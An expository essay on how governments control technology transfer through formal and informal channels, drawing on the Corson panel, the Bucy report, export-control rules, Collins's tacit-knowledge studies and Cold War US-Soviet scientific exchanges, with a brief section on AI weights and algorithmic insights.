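# Controlling technology transfer through formal and informal channels

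## What formal and informal channels are, and what they carry

Technology transfer is the movement of technical knowledge, or of objects that embody it, from people who have it to people who want it. Most of it happens through ordinary trade and science. Governments interfere when the recipient is a military rival. Since the 1940s, the United States and its allies have licensed exports, screened foreign visitors and bargained over the terms of scientific exchanges. They can rarely keep a technology to themselves for good, so they usually hope to protect their lead time, which is how long a rival needs to reach a capability they already have.

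One familiar view is that a government can tightly control official exchanges, licences and sales, but that know-how still leaks out through conversations, visits and job moves. Know-how here means the detailed practical knowledge of how to design or make something, much of which nobody writes down. The view combines three claims, and each could be true even if the others were false.

Licence conditions, visit records and inspectors' reports provide direct evidence on whether governments can supervise official exchanges. But supervision would achieve little if it were easy only because little of value passed through those exchanges.

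It is harder to establish that private contacts carry know-how that matters. This requires showing both that two engineers met and that the recipient built something sooner or better as a result.

The remaining claim is that tightening controls on official channels shifts transfers to private ones. Testing it requires cases in which the same buyer sought the same technology through an official channel before the controls were tightened and through a private one afterward.

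### Formal, informal and covert

A formal channel is contact under an agreement, licence or contract whose terms are on record and open to inspection. Examples include the sale of a machine tool under licence and a research visit under a treaty between two academies. An informal channel is contact between individuals outside such terms, for example through a dinner conversation, a private visit, consulting or a new job. Covert acquisition means getting technology by espionage, theft or fraud.

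Informal channels differ from covert acquisition in that they can transfer technology without anyone intending it, though the two are easy to confuse because both tend to go unrecorded. For example, an engineer who changes employers takes her experience with her, whether or not the new employer hired her for it.

Contacts also differ in who runs them (official or private), whether they need a government's permission (licensed or unlicensed), and whether the participants hide them (open or secret). People often treat these distinctions as one, but even a private meeting of the kind scientists routinely hold openly can need a licence. In February 1980 the American Vacuum Society, a private scientific body, sponsored an international conference on bubble memory, which stores computer data in tiny magnetised regions. As Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *The Historical Context of National Security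 Concerns About Science and Technology*, the society learned that it would need an export licence before it could admit scientists from the Communist bloc. In the same month the State Department told the organisers of a larger meeting, on fusion research, that eight Soviet scientists would not get visas. A visa refusal keeps a person out regardless of what they might have learned, whereas a licensing decision is meant to depend on the information.

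### The Corson panel's list of channels

The most useful early inventory of channels is in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), written by a panel known as the Corson panel after its chairman, Dale Corson. The panel's task was to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of controlling open scientific communication, and US intelligence agencies gave it secret briefings on what the Soviet Union was acquiring. The panel divided channels into overt and covert. The last column below has been added to sort them by kind of contact.

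| Channel | Panel's heading | Kind of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Legal direct equipment purchases | Overt | Formal |
| Legal third-country purchases | Overt | Formal |
| Equipment captured in wars | Overt | None |
| Legal licences and patents | Overt | Formal for licences; none for patents, which anyone can read |
| Turn-key plant sales (complete factories, ready to run) | Overt | Formal |
| Joint ventures | Overt | Formal |
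| Direct commercial know-how | Overt | Formal if a contract covers it, otherwise informal |
| Trade shows, exhibits, conferences | Overt | Mostly informal |
| Academic exchanges | Overt | Formal terms, with informal contact inside them |
| Open literature, including government publications | Overt | None |
| Deliberate US government leaks | Overt | Informal |
| Illegal direct equipment purchases | Covert | Covert acquisition |
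| Illegal third-country diversions | Covert | Covert acquisition |
| Bribes to Western nationals | Covert | Covert acquisition |
| Third-country visitors to the United States | Covert | Informal, unless the visitor is spying |
| Industrial espionage | Covert | Covert acquisition |
| Foreign agents | Covert | Covert acquisition |

The overt heading covers both the sale of an entire factory and a chat at a trade show, which pose quite different problems for supervision. The list has no separate entry for job moves. That is understandable in a list about the Soviet Union, where few American engineers were likely to seek work, but it makes the list a poor guide to industries in which people change employers every few years.

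### What each channel is good for

The National Academies panel distinguished four kinds of information that researchers have and could transfer: scientific theory; knowledge of who is working on what and how far they have got; information embodied in equipment; and experimental and procedural know-how, which people gain by watching and doing.

Theory can be conveyed well in print. News of other people's progress spreads through both print and conversation, so conferences are a good channel for it. Sharing theory or news doesn't require the parties to spend long together. Equipment has to be moved physically, whether it is bought, diverted or captured, which gives customs officers a chance to stop it.

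Scientific papers mostly leave out procedural know-how. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which its holders cannot fully state and others learn by working beside them. The panel said that such know-how usually passes through a kind of apprenticeship, such as a long exchange visit in which the guest joins continuing research, and reported that this kind of transfer was a leading concern of the US intelligence agencies. A Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy, president of Texas Instruments, had already urged the government to worry less about products and more about design and manufacturing know-how.

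This somewhat weakens the familiar view. Apprenticeship takes months, and months of access usually require an agreement, a visa and a host institution. The channel best suited to tacit knowledge may well be a formal one, even if the valuable part happens at the laboratory bench and the agreement doesn't describe it. A private conversation is short, and by the panel's account it suits theory and news better than technique.

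### Why a count of transfers does not measure harm

Between a rival's wish for a technology and a stronger army, the panel set out four steps:

1. the rival attempts to obtain information;
2. the information actually reaches the rival's country;
3. the rival absorbs it into its own technology;
4. its military strength improves as a result.

The evidence gets weaker at each step of a transfer. In 1982 the panel found fairly extensive evidence of Soviet-bloc attempts to acquire technology, and some individual losses were well documented. The evidence on absorption was incomplete, and the evidence on military significance was largely fragmentary. A government needs to know about military significance when deciding what to control.

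The number of attempts or acquisitions does not measure the harm they cause. US intelligence could report, for example, that the Soviet bloc had acquired hundreds of pieces of equipment for preparing the silicon wafers from which chip makers cut chips. Whether the machines ran, and whether their output went into weapons, depends on absorptive capacity, which is the recipient's ability to put acquired technology to use, given its skills, equipment and organisation. If a rival makes a hundred attempts in one year and fifty the next, and a single acquisition ends up improving a missile in each year, the number of attempts halves but the harm stays the same.

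Counts of attempts also include only what analysts detect. A new office set up to look for technology theft will find more of it even if theft has not increased. Conversations leave few traces, so a low count of informal transfers is weak evidence that few occur.

The panel reasoned that analysts could measure the harm done through any one channel only by tracing information from its American origin, through the channel, into a specific military application, and doing so for enough cases to generalise. It added that this would be difficult even for transfers within one country, where researchers could interview everybody involved.

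### How export control works

An export control system starts with a list of controlled items. In the mid-1980s, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, the American list of dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses) ran to 128 pages and 240 entries. Some entries were exact, such as pulse modulators above a stated peak power. Others were broad categories, such as "other electronic and precision instruments", meant to cover new products that no entry yet named. The State Department kept a separate, stricter list for weapons.

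An exporter then needs a licence, which can be a standing permission that covers many shipments or an approval the government grants on application. The strictness of the requirement depends on the item's military importance, its destination and sometimes the value of the shipment. Licensing is the clearest example of a formal channel because the application records who wants what and for what purpose.

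Requiring an export licence does little if the buyer can get the same machine from an ally. The NATO countries except Iceland, and Japan, therefore coordinated their controls during the Cold War through the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which dates from 1949. CoCom kept three lists, for munitions, nuclear items and dual-use goods. It had no treaty basis, and its decisions took effect only through each member's national policy. Those policies sometimes differed significantly, as Wallerstein notes, so controls on even the formal channel were only as strict as those of the most lenient government that could supply the goods.

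Under American law, a deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the rule, and its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Letting someone inspect an item can be a release if the inspection reveals controlled technology, and so can describing the technology to them. An engineer in Ohio who explains a controlled process to a visiting foreign colleague may therefore have made an export.

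The definition used to be wider. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also listed the use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States", which comes close to describing a move to a job abroad. The current wording, which dates from 2016, omits that item. Passing controlled technology to foreign colleagues by word of mouth still counts, whether in the United States or abroad.

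Two large exemptions limit these rules, and both depend on openness and hardly at all on how useful the information might be to a rival. Published information is exempt once anyone can get it and freely pass it on, whether from a library, an open conference or a public website. The results of fundamental research are also exempt, provided that the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or security reasons. Controlled technology brought into the laboratory for the research stays controlled, and a result that the institution decides to keep to itself can come under the rules.

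Many private conversations are thus already covered by the law, at least on paper, but officials have no point at which to observe them. Officials can check a crate when it passes through a port, but they have a record of an explanation given in a corridor only if the speaker thinks to apply for a licence first.

Tighter licensing may also push foreign collectors toward other channels. US intelligence officials told the National Academies panel in 1982 that collectors would turn increasingly to universities as controls on other sources tightened. The panel did not think anyone could usefully forecast what share of the leakage would come through scientific communication, partly because controls on the other routes still needed much improvement.

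A more recent example suggests that displacement need not lead to private contacts. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to stop buyers from getting around restrictions on advanced American chips by using them remotely in third-country data centres. Renting computing time is a commercial contract, so if Chinese firms that could not buy chips rented them instead, the traffic moved from one formal channel to another. The BIS announcement gives no figures for how much traffic moved this way.

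### Weights, distillation and insights

Model weights are one of three things in AI worth a rival's effort to obtain. They are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and whoever holds the file can run the model. In the Corson panel's scheme, weights resemble equipment because they are a discrete object that a company can lock up and a thief can take whole. The United States put certain weights on its control list in January 2025, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and deleted the entry in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

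Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The copier needs only the original model's answers, which may be available to any paying customer.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Such insights cast some doubt on the idea that know-how needs an apprenticeship. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, points out that some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. Experts at the study's workshop thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through a casual conversation at a party, though they were not reporting an actual leak. The study adds a condition the Corson panel would have recognised, that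 a stolen training recipe is of little use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it.

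## Ranking the channels: the Bucy report and the laser builders

The Corson panel listed the channels through which technology could reach the Soviet bloc but did not rank them. J. Fred Bucy's Pentagon task force had tried to rank them six years earlier. The Defense Department's research director had asked the Defense Science Board, a body of technical advisers, to identify every technology that needed the strongest protection. In response, Bucy's group wrote the board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report.

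The task force chose four industries from the full list (airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, mainly chips) and gave each to a subcommittee. Most members were senior people at companies in those industries. Boeing, Lockheed, General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and Hewlett-Packard all sent someone, and Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the solid-state group. Each subcommittee compared its industry in the United States, Europe and East Asia, judged how far the Communist countries had got, and reviewed the ways technology passes from a company to a foreign customer.

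All four groups judged that know-how mattered far more to a country's strength than research results did. The jet engine group thought the critical know-how was in design and development, since the fundamental science was largely public, while the chip makers thought it was in manufacturing. The airframe and instrument groups used phrases such as "corporate memory", meaning that much of the experience belonged to a group of people and the way they worked together.

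### Seventeen mechanisms in order

The task force ranked 17 mechanisms by how well each transfers technology. The table keeps the task force's order and four bands, and adds the last column.

| Rank | Mechanism | Effectiveness | Kind of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turnkey factories | High | Formal |
| 2 | Licences with extensive teaching | High | Formal |
| 3 | Joint ventures | High | Formal |
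| 4 | Technical exchange with continuing contact | High | Formal terms, with informal contact inside them |
| 5 | Training in high-technology areas | High | Usually formal |
| 6 | Processing equipment, with know-how | Effective | Formal |
| 7 | Engineering documents and technical data | Effective | Usually formal |
| 8 | Consulting | Effective | Formal through a company, informal if private |
| 9 | Licences, with know-how | Effective | Formal |
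| 10 | Documented proposals | Moderate | On paper, but before any contract |
| 11 | Processing equipment, without know-how | Moderate | Formal |
| 12 | Commercial visits | Moderate | Mostly informal |
| 13 | Licences, without know-how | Low | Formal |
| 14 | Product sales, without maintenance and operating data | Low | Formal |
| 15 | Undocumented proposals | Low | Informal |
| 16 | Commercial literature | Low | None |
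| 17 | Trade exhibits | Low | Mostly informal |

The task force wanted tight control at the top of the table and none at the bottom. It admitted that the ranking was arbitrary and warned against treating it as a measurement, but considered the close agreement among the four subcommittees significant.

The ranking follows how hard the donor works at teaching. In an active transfer, donor and recipient communicate often and about specifics. The recipient asks for information, tries it, runs into a new problem and asks again. This usually continues for several years, until the recipient can do the job alone. In a passive transfer, the donor only sells or shows a product, or hands over information that anyone could get.

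Active transfer also depends on the recipient's absorptive capacity. The task force believed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had the clear goals, money, competent people and suppliers needed in the four industries. Passive transfer helps a little, because a country that sees which approach worked elsewhere can put its resources into that approach. But the subcommittees thought that engineers rarely discovered current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart.

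An official can learn very little about a transfer from what the parties call their contract. Licences appear in the table at ranks 2, 9 and 13. A bare patent licence gives a company the right to make something but no know-how. Often the company has already worked out the process itself, and the patent holder demands a licence only when the product appears on the market.

The strongest channels here are factories, licences and joint ventures, all of which require negotiated, signed contracts. This conflicts with the common view that know-how mostly leaks through private contacts. The task force wrote that the detailed knowledge of how to do things was "not likely to be transferred inadvertently". But formality alone does not make a channel strong. Product sales and patent licences are as formal as joint ventures, yet they rank near the bottom because they involve no teaching.

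The task force made one large exception for objects, which was keystone equipment. A keystone machine completes a production line and lets the factory make full use of the rest of it. Suppose a line for a military component needs ten machines, and the factory can buy nine of them anywhere because they are general-purpose tools. The tenth is the keystone, and refusing to sell it holds up the entire line. Computer-controlled manufacturing and test equipment is often the keystone because it is fast, precise and adaptable to new products. A keystone machine does not teach anyone to design the component, and the task force's own table ranks equipment without know-how only 11th, but the task force still wanted priority control over such machines. A control policy therefore cannot rest only on a ranking of how much each mechanism teaches.

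### Lead time, and when to refuse a sale

The task force wanted controls to protect lead time, which it described as extremely perishable. The leading country has to find each improvement for itself, while a follower makes its own improvements and also picks up whatever has become common knowledge, so it gains ground even if nobody teaches it.

How much the leader loses from a transfer depends on the kind of advance. Evolutionary advances are the small improvements engineers make in their ordinary work. Revolutionary advances depart from current practice and lift a country to a level it might not reach for years by small steps.

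An example with invented numbers illustrates the task force's rule. Suppose the American process is at level 10 on some scale of capability, the rival's is at level 7, and the rival climbs 1.5 levels a year through its own work and general diffusion. Without help, the rival will reach today's American level in two years. If an American company offers to sell a level-8 process that it has already surpassed, the sale would save the rival eight months, and an official might well approve it. Selling the level-10 process would save the rival two years, so approving that sale would be a harder decision.

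If an American laboratory finds a quite different process and jumps to level 16, the rival would need six years to reach that level, and probably longer because few people understand the new process and little of it is common knowledge. In this case, the rule is to refuse to transfer any of the key elements that made the jump possible.

How far the recipient advances also matters. A country at level 1 would gain six years from the level-10 process, even though American engineers reached that level through small improvements. The task force treated a package of that size much like a breakthrough.

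The rule is harder to apply than the arithmetic suggests, because an official has to know the rival's current manufacturing practice and rate of progress, and a military rival has every reason to hide both. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), raised other difficulties. Technology that is obsolete in the West may still strengthen the Soviet or Chinese military, and a buyer can assemble a complete process from purchases that each look harmless.

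### Where the licensing effort went

In the mid-1970s the government's Office of Export Control received more than two hundred licence requests a day. Only 20 to 25 of them concerned Communist countries, and officials dealt with about a third of those within three weeks. As far as the Defense Science Board task force could tell, officials gave the sale of a product the same attention as a contract to teach a manufacturing process. Routine sales took up too much of their time, and the task force called this emphasis "inverse to the need".

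It proposed approving most product sales quickly and judging the doubtful ones by what the product could do, regardless of the buyer's promised use. One suggested target was to answer 90% of all requests within ten days. The members accepted that some undesirable technology would get out as a result.

They had little faith in the conditions that officials attached to licences. A company selling a large computer to a Communist country might have to keep staff on site and report in detail each month on how the customer used the machine, which made the seller responsible for informing on its own customer. OTA analysts described such an arrangement at the Kama River truck factory in the Soviet Union, where the American supplier submitted its reports as voluminous computer printouts. The analysts had good reason to believe that officials made spot checks at most.

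Know-how posed a more basic problem, because no inspector can take back a process that the recipient has learned. A government can therefore control the formal channels tightly, but mostly by refusing permission before the teaching starts. Supervising the contract afterwards does much less, even with excellent records. This limit qualifies the first half of the familiar view.

### The private contacts that the task force did not study

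The task force listed only mechanisms that industrial companies encounter, and the list omits job moves. It includes consulting and training, but the members also worried about individuals who arranged these for themselves. For example, an American might hire himself out to set up production in a Communist country, and citizens of Communist countries were training at advanced American institutes and laboratories. Some Americans were also becoming partners in foreign firms that passed on embargoed technology. As with private conversations, the law already covered much of this on paper, but the people involved might not know that, and the government might never learn what they were doing.

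The members also worried about scientific exchanges between governments, because these clearly had the potential for active transfer. The task force did not rank the exchanges or examine the joint commissions that oversaw US-Soviet cooperation, but it asked the Pentagon to study them along with the consultants and trainees.

The Bucy report is weak evidence that private contacts transfer little technology, because executives ranked the channels their companies could see. A company may not know that one of its engineers consults abroad during his holidays.

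No one followed a sample of transfers to find out what the recipients could build afterwards. The executives also had a stake in the answer, since lighter controls on finished products suited companies that sold them. But they proposed tighter controls on know-how, which companies also sold. In three of the four industries, they found companies selling know-how that competitors regarded as proprietary, apparently attracted by large cash payments or exclusive access to a state-controlled market.

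The OTA assessment includes an estimate from the period that buying a licence moves a field forward by seven to eight years, buying know-how by three to five, and coproduction, in which two firms divide up the manufacture of a product, by one or two. The task force, by contrast, had put coproduction among the highly effective mechanisms. The estimate does not separate bare patent licences from those that come with teaching, so it may not contradict the ranking, but it does suggest that nobody had good numbers.

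### Who managed to build the laser

Better evidence about personal contact comes from outside export control. *The TEA Set* (1974), a field study by the sociologist Harry Collins, traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, roughly twice the pressure anyone else had managed. Its builders have to send an even electrical discharge through the gas before the current collapses into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory got one working in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970.

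Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from. The case suited his purpose because he could easily judge a laboratory's success by whether its laser worked.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. In four of the twelve transfers he mapped, someone had moved between laboratories for a long period.

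In Physics Today's *Q&A*, an interview many years later, Collins explained one reason the written instructions failed. A circuit diagram shows a capacitor connected to the laser's top electrode. Someone working from the diagram naturally puts the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the electrode is then too long, and its inductance (opposition to rapid changes in current) keeps the laser from firing. People who had visited another laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

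This tacit knowledge is simple enough to state in a sentence once somebody has noticed it, but the experts often had not. Many attempts failed even after a visit, and the learners went back or telephoned again. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly. Collins estimated that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

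He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. If this is generally true, an intermediary with a full set of documents is a much worse source than a practitioner.

Some laboratories also withheld information during visits. None refused a visit outright, but some showed only part of the apparatus or answered questions without volunteering anything. One scientist told Collins that he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth".

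Most of these links grew out of friendships, shared training or earlier exchanges of information, although a few also rested on formal ties between government laboratories. A good deal of useful technique therefore passed through the kinds of contact that the executives ranked 12th or left out. Yet these contacts were active in the task force's sense, because the learner tried something, failed and came back with a question. Collins's evidence supports the distinction between active and passive transfer but undermines any assumption that active transfer needs a contract.

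Findings about this laser may not apply to a jet engine. The laser's parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. The learners were physicists with suitable equipment. Collins warned that the field he had chosen was unusually favourable to his argument because it was new and experimental. He also did not rule out independent invention. A British defence laboratory and a French one had been no more than six months behind the Canadians, with a more advanced design.

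### Three weeks with a piece of sapphire

The second study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001), is about know-how that travelled from Russia to the West. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material with a high quality factor, or Q, which means it rings for a very long time when struck. A group at Moscow State University had reported Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire for about 20 years. Until 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian results.

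In the summer of 1998 members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high value. Working alone, the Glasgow group tried 20 arrangements on a crystal he had left behind and reached only about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal had never been as good as he had said. He returned the following summer with another one, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured more than 100 million. American-grown sapphire gave a similar result, which makes it unlikely that the Russians had merely been using special crystals. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

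Much of what they learned was how to hang the crystal without losing energy through the thread. The Russian used very fine Chinese silk, kept the thread short and adjusted the clamp again and again. He greased the thread with lard, or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. He also used a poorer vacuum in trial runs, which roughly halved the two and a half hours the Glasgow group had spent pumping out the air each time. The group's leader thought the main lesson was patience, since the Russian would keep trying for days before he accepted a low reading.

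Collins used the case to separate five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on by personal contact:

- Concealed knowledge is what the expert chooses to hide or a journal has no room to print.
- Mismatched salience arises when two experimenters attend to different variables, so that one does not know what to ask and the other does not think to mention it.
- Ostensive knowledge is what a person can show but words and diagrams cannot convey, such as how much grease is enough.
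- Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that matters without either person realising it.
- Uncognised knowledge is like the ability to speak one's native language, which people have without knowing how they do it. Collins saw none of this change hands in the sapphire case.

An official can forbid a host to reveal a trick that the host is deliberately concealing, but unless visitors are kept out of the laboratory, it is much harder to stop them from picking up a habit that nobody has noticed.

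The visits also had an effect that the Bucy ranking leaves out. They convinced the Glasgow group that the Russian results were real before anyone there had seen a high reading, so the group kept trying through months of failure. Knowing that something can be done, and roughly how hard it will be, helps a rival even when it learns no technique.

The two sides spent about three weeks together, spread over a year. That is much shorter than the long exchange visits that worried the Corson panel, though here experts were learning a single measurement. The role of contact is also hard to isolate, because the Russian brought silk thread and crystals as well as skill. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Moscow result, using tungsten wire. Contact was therefore not the only way to get the result, though it was probably the quicker one for Glasgow.

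### Could the world forget how to build a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, took the idea much further, using the history of nuclear weapons and designers' recollections to argue that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, become uninvented. A country that later wanted the bomb would be closer to reinventing it than copying it.

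They gave an example in The Independent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project first thought the hard part would be making enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

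This argument faces several objections. The size of the staff shows that there was a great deal of engineering to do, but not that the engineers couldn't have written down what they learned. Designers may also overrate how much their craft depends on people like themselves. And Los Alamos had no experienced bomb designers to learn from, so a determined state can evidently develop the tacit knowledge from scratch. MacKenzie and Spinardi allow for this when they discuss reinvention. They predict a delay, and its length determines how much lead time is gained.

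A country's main obstacle may be something other than a lack of know-how. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, examines how essential tacit knowledge is to the spread of nuclear weapons. Its partial list of what a new nuclear state needs begins with enriched uranium or plutonium and also includes processing plants, money and institutions able to manage a large construction project. A government that cannot get the uranium or plutonium gains little from a visiting weapons designer.

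### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

Following Bucy's advice, the Defense Department set out to list a small and fairly stable set of technologies on which America's military lead depended. Officials would deny these to every Communist country and stop worrying about many of the products on the existing control lists. Congress endorsed the project.

According to OTA, the first version, in January 1979, named 15 broad areas, including software, large computer systems, chip design and manufacture, advanced optics and undersea systems. Groups of industry volunteers and officials then had to identify the critical technologies within each area. By November they had made some progress in nine areas, and the Pentagon would not predict when they would finish. OTA took the delay as a sign of how hard the job was even for the country's best technical experts.

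By 1982 the Militarily Critical Technologies List ran to 700 pages. In the National Academies' *Improving the Current System*, the Corson panel found it "too unwieldy" to guide controls on scientific communication. The latest draft included methods for the volume production of microwave tubes, and magnet materials such as samarium cobalt, which manufacturers in several parts of the world used in ordinary commercial work. Bucy's task force had wanted officials to look hard at a few dangerous transfers, but a list this long did not help them choose which ones.

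The panel recommended cutting the list drastically, for example by dropping both technologies that would not soon improve Soviet defences and the science behind technologies that were changing only slowly. It also found that people without a secret clearance could not read the list, so many researchers who had to obey the export rules could not find out which technologies worried the government.

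## The Soviet Union: scientific exchanges, spies and front companies

Bucy's task force left scientific exchanges for others to study. These exchanges began with an agreement that the American and Soviet governments signed in January 1958. It provided for reciprocal visits in education, culture and information. At the Soviets' suggestion, it also allowed the two countries' academies of sciences to work out their own programme, which they did in 1959.

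Soviet officials were keen on exchanges about technology, while American officials cared more about cultural and informational activities. According to the National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the Americans often held back approval of technical exchanges until Moscow accepted these activities. They also hoped that Soviet scientists who saw American achievements for themselves would help make the Soviet Union a little more like the United States.

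The academies' programme was small. Early visits lasted up to several weeks, and visits of up to a year became common in the late 1960s. By the mid-1970s each side was sending the other 167 person-months of visitors a year, equivalent to about 14 people staying all year. Budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the programme, reduced this to 50 person-months by the early 1980s.

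Détente, the easing of tension between the two governments in the 1970s, brought many more visitors. Henry Kissinger promoted 11 intergovernmental agreements in science and technology, and the one on atomic energy alone led to hundreds of exchanges. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, estimated in *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* that nearly 1,000 Soviet visitors a year came in the late 1970s under agreements with individual American agencies such as NASA (Phillips, 1986, although the paper is signed by another Heritage fellow, Mikhail Tsypkin).

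### Nominations, visas and itineraries

A Soviet scientist who wanted to work in an American laboratory needed a nomination from Soviet institutions, which also proposed his field of study. By the mid-1980s an intelligence committee, the Committee on Exchanges, was screening nominations in science and technology and advising the State Department, which made the final decision on visas. The visa could bar him from particular laboratories or from discussing particular topics. After he arrived, the FBI might monitor him.

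In April 1982 the CIA described 50 proposals a year for exchanges of graduate students and young faculty, in a paper included in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). It reported that more than a third had been completely unacceptable in each of the previous two years because of the technology the United States might lose. Many others went ahead only after officials changed the programme or limited access.

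This exchange was among the easier ones to supervise. The International Research and Exchanges Board, which ran it, obtained details of Soviet nominees well in advance. The agencies running the larger programmes did not always require this, so the intelligence services could hardly check the names. According to the Heritage paper, the State Department of the 1970s gave a visa to almost any Soviet citizen who applied. When officials reviewed the exchanges late in the Carter presidency, they found that nobody managed them centrally and that many projects had gone ahead because they served détente. They also could not establish how much the government was spending on the exchanges.

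The American government could control official exchanges tightly, and increasingly did in the early 1980s, but it had chosen not to for most of the 1970s.

Tighter control also hurt American science. Some hosts appealed against visa refusals, arguing that they would clearly gain from the visits because their own work was already in print while the Soviet work was largely unknown. They had little success. An academy panel under Carl Kaysen had surveyed more than 100 American participants in 1977 and concluded that the Americans had probably taught more than they had learned, though it expected the balance to even out. The panel worried little about losing sensitive technology because the programme dealt mainly with basic research. This argument became weaker as the academies, partly under Soviet pressure, slowly added engineering and industrial subjects.

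Moscow also controlled who travelled. Philip Handler, president of the US academy, complained to Congress in 1978 that when Americans invited a particular Soviet scientist, they were regularly told that he could not come and that they should accept somebody else.

### Earth scientists and their working groups

Personal collaboration nevertheless grew inside these official programmes. *A Common Language of the Earth* (Amramina, 2021) traces how this happened among climatologists, geologists and geophysicists, who worked together mainly under an intergovernmental agreement on environmental protection with 11 working groups. Mid-level scientists from both countries met in the field, in laboratories and at symposia to study subjects such as past climates and earthquake prediction. They learned each other's languages, exchanged Christmas cards and defended their joint work when political relations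 soured.

Historians have often described Cold War science exchanges as ideological contests that produced little science because of official control. Amramina argues that the earth science projects became highly productive, and credits the participants' energy and commitment.

Part of her evidence comes from interviews with 23 American and 11 Russian participants. People who remember a collaboration fondly are more likely to talk about it, and she found the Russians harder to persuade to be interviewed. Many of them had found the work stressful because they had to satisfy the security services and could not speak as spontaneously as the Americans. The study covers how scientists managed to work together, not whether either country gained a military technology. Earth science was also a relatively open field in the Soviet Union, although one of the shared subjects, the verification of nuclear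 tests, had an obvious military side.

These friendships were informal, but they depended on formal arrangements for visas, travel and permission to meet. Personal contact could nevertheless continue when official meetings stopped. In February 1980 the American academy suspended the academies' joint workshops and seminars in protest at the Soviet government's treatment of the physicist Andrei Sakharov. It left individual visits to each scientist's conscience, and these continued through the channel that the governments had opened.

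### What the Corson panel learned

In 1982 the National Academies panel under Dale Corson tried to find out how much harm such contacts had done. The CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the interagency committee on technology transfer gave the panel secret briefings. Six members received fuller briefings, drawn from every kind of source, and reported back to the others. The interagency committee had begun work only in late 1981, and nobody had yet organised the reports of losses to show what share came from universities.

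The panel heard that the Soviet Union had a system for collecting what its scientists learned abroad. It advised readers to assume that almost every Soviet technical visitor to the United States had been briefed before leaving home on what to look for. Soviet visitors to other countries certainly had to report on what they had learned, and there was some evidence that a good report improved a scientist's chances of travelling again. An American host might therefore not realize that his guest was gathering information for a Soviet ministry.

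Yet these contacts seemed to yield little. Admiral Bobby Inman, deputy director of the CIA, had told a Senate subcommittee that only "a small percentage" of the militarily relevant information the Soviet Union acquired came from communications involving scientists and students. The panel looked at the reported incidents and found four kinds of abuse:

- visitors studied subjects outside their agreed field;
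- visitors could not account for their time, or spent too much of it collecting unrelated material, for example in the library;
- visitors tried to get round the limits in their visa, exchange agreement or itinerary, and sometimes succeeded;
- in one or two cases, visitors did something clearly illegal for an intelligence service.

The panel found no Soviet military system that had identifiably benefited from any of these incidents. None of the agencies could point to specific damage to national security from information that came from American academics.

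The list also reflects what supervisors can see. All four abuses break a law or a recorded condition, so a host or an FBI officer could notice them. A visitor who kept to the agreed programme and went home with a valuable laboratory technique would not appear on the list. The government worried about such visitors too, and the panel accepted that its negative finding could be interpreted in different ways because the evidence was incomplete and anecdotal. The finding also rested on a very demanding test, a link to a particular Soviet weapon.

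### Two forecasts of displacement

Tighter controls elsewhere were one reason the intelligence agencies warned the panel of a shift towards universities. Soviet planners had also become more interested in emerging technologies, and the agencies believed that American universities were doing more research in those areas, particularly on manufacturing processes.

The panel replied that Soviet interest in the science behind new weapons would not necessarily hurt the United States. Any military benefit from basic science would be a long way off, and the Soviet Union could probably get the same knowledge from other countries. The panel saw gaps in the controls on other routes, including CoCom's limited membership and the difficulty of stopping Soviet collectors in non-aligned countries.

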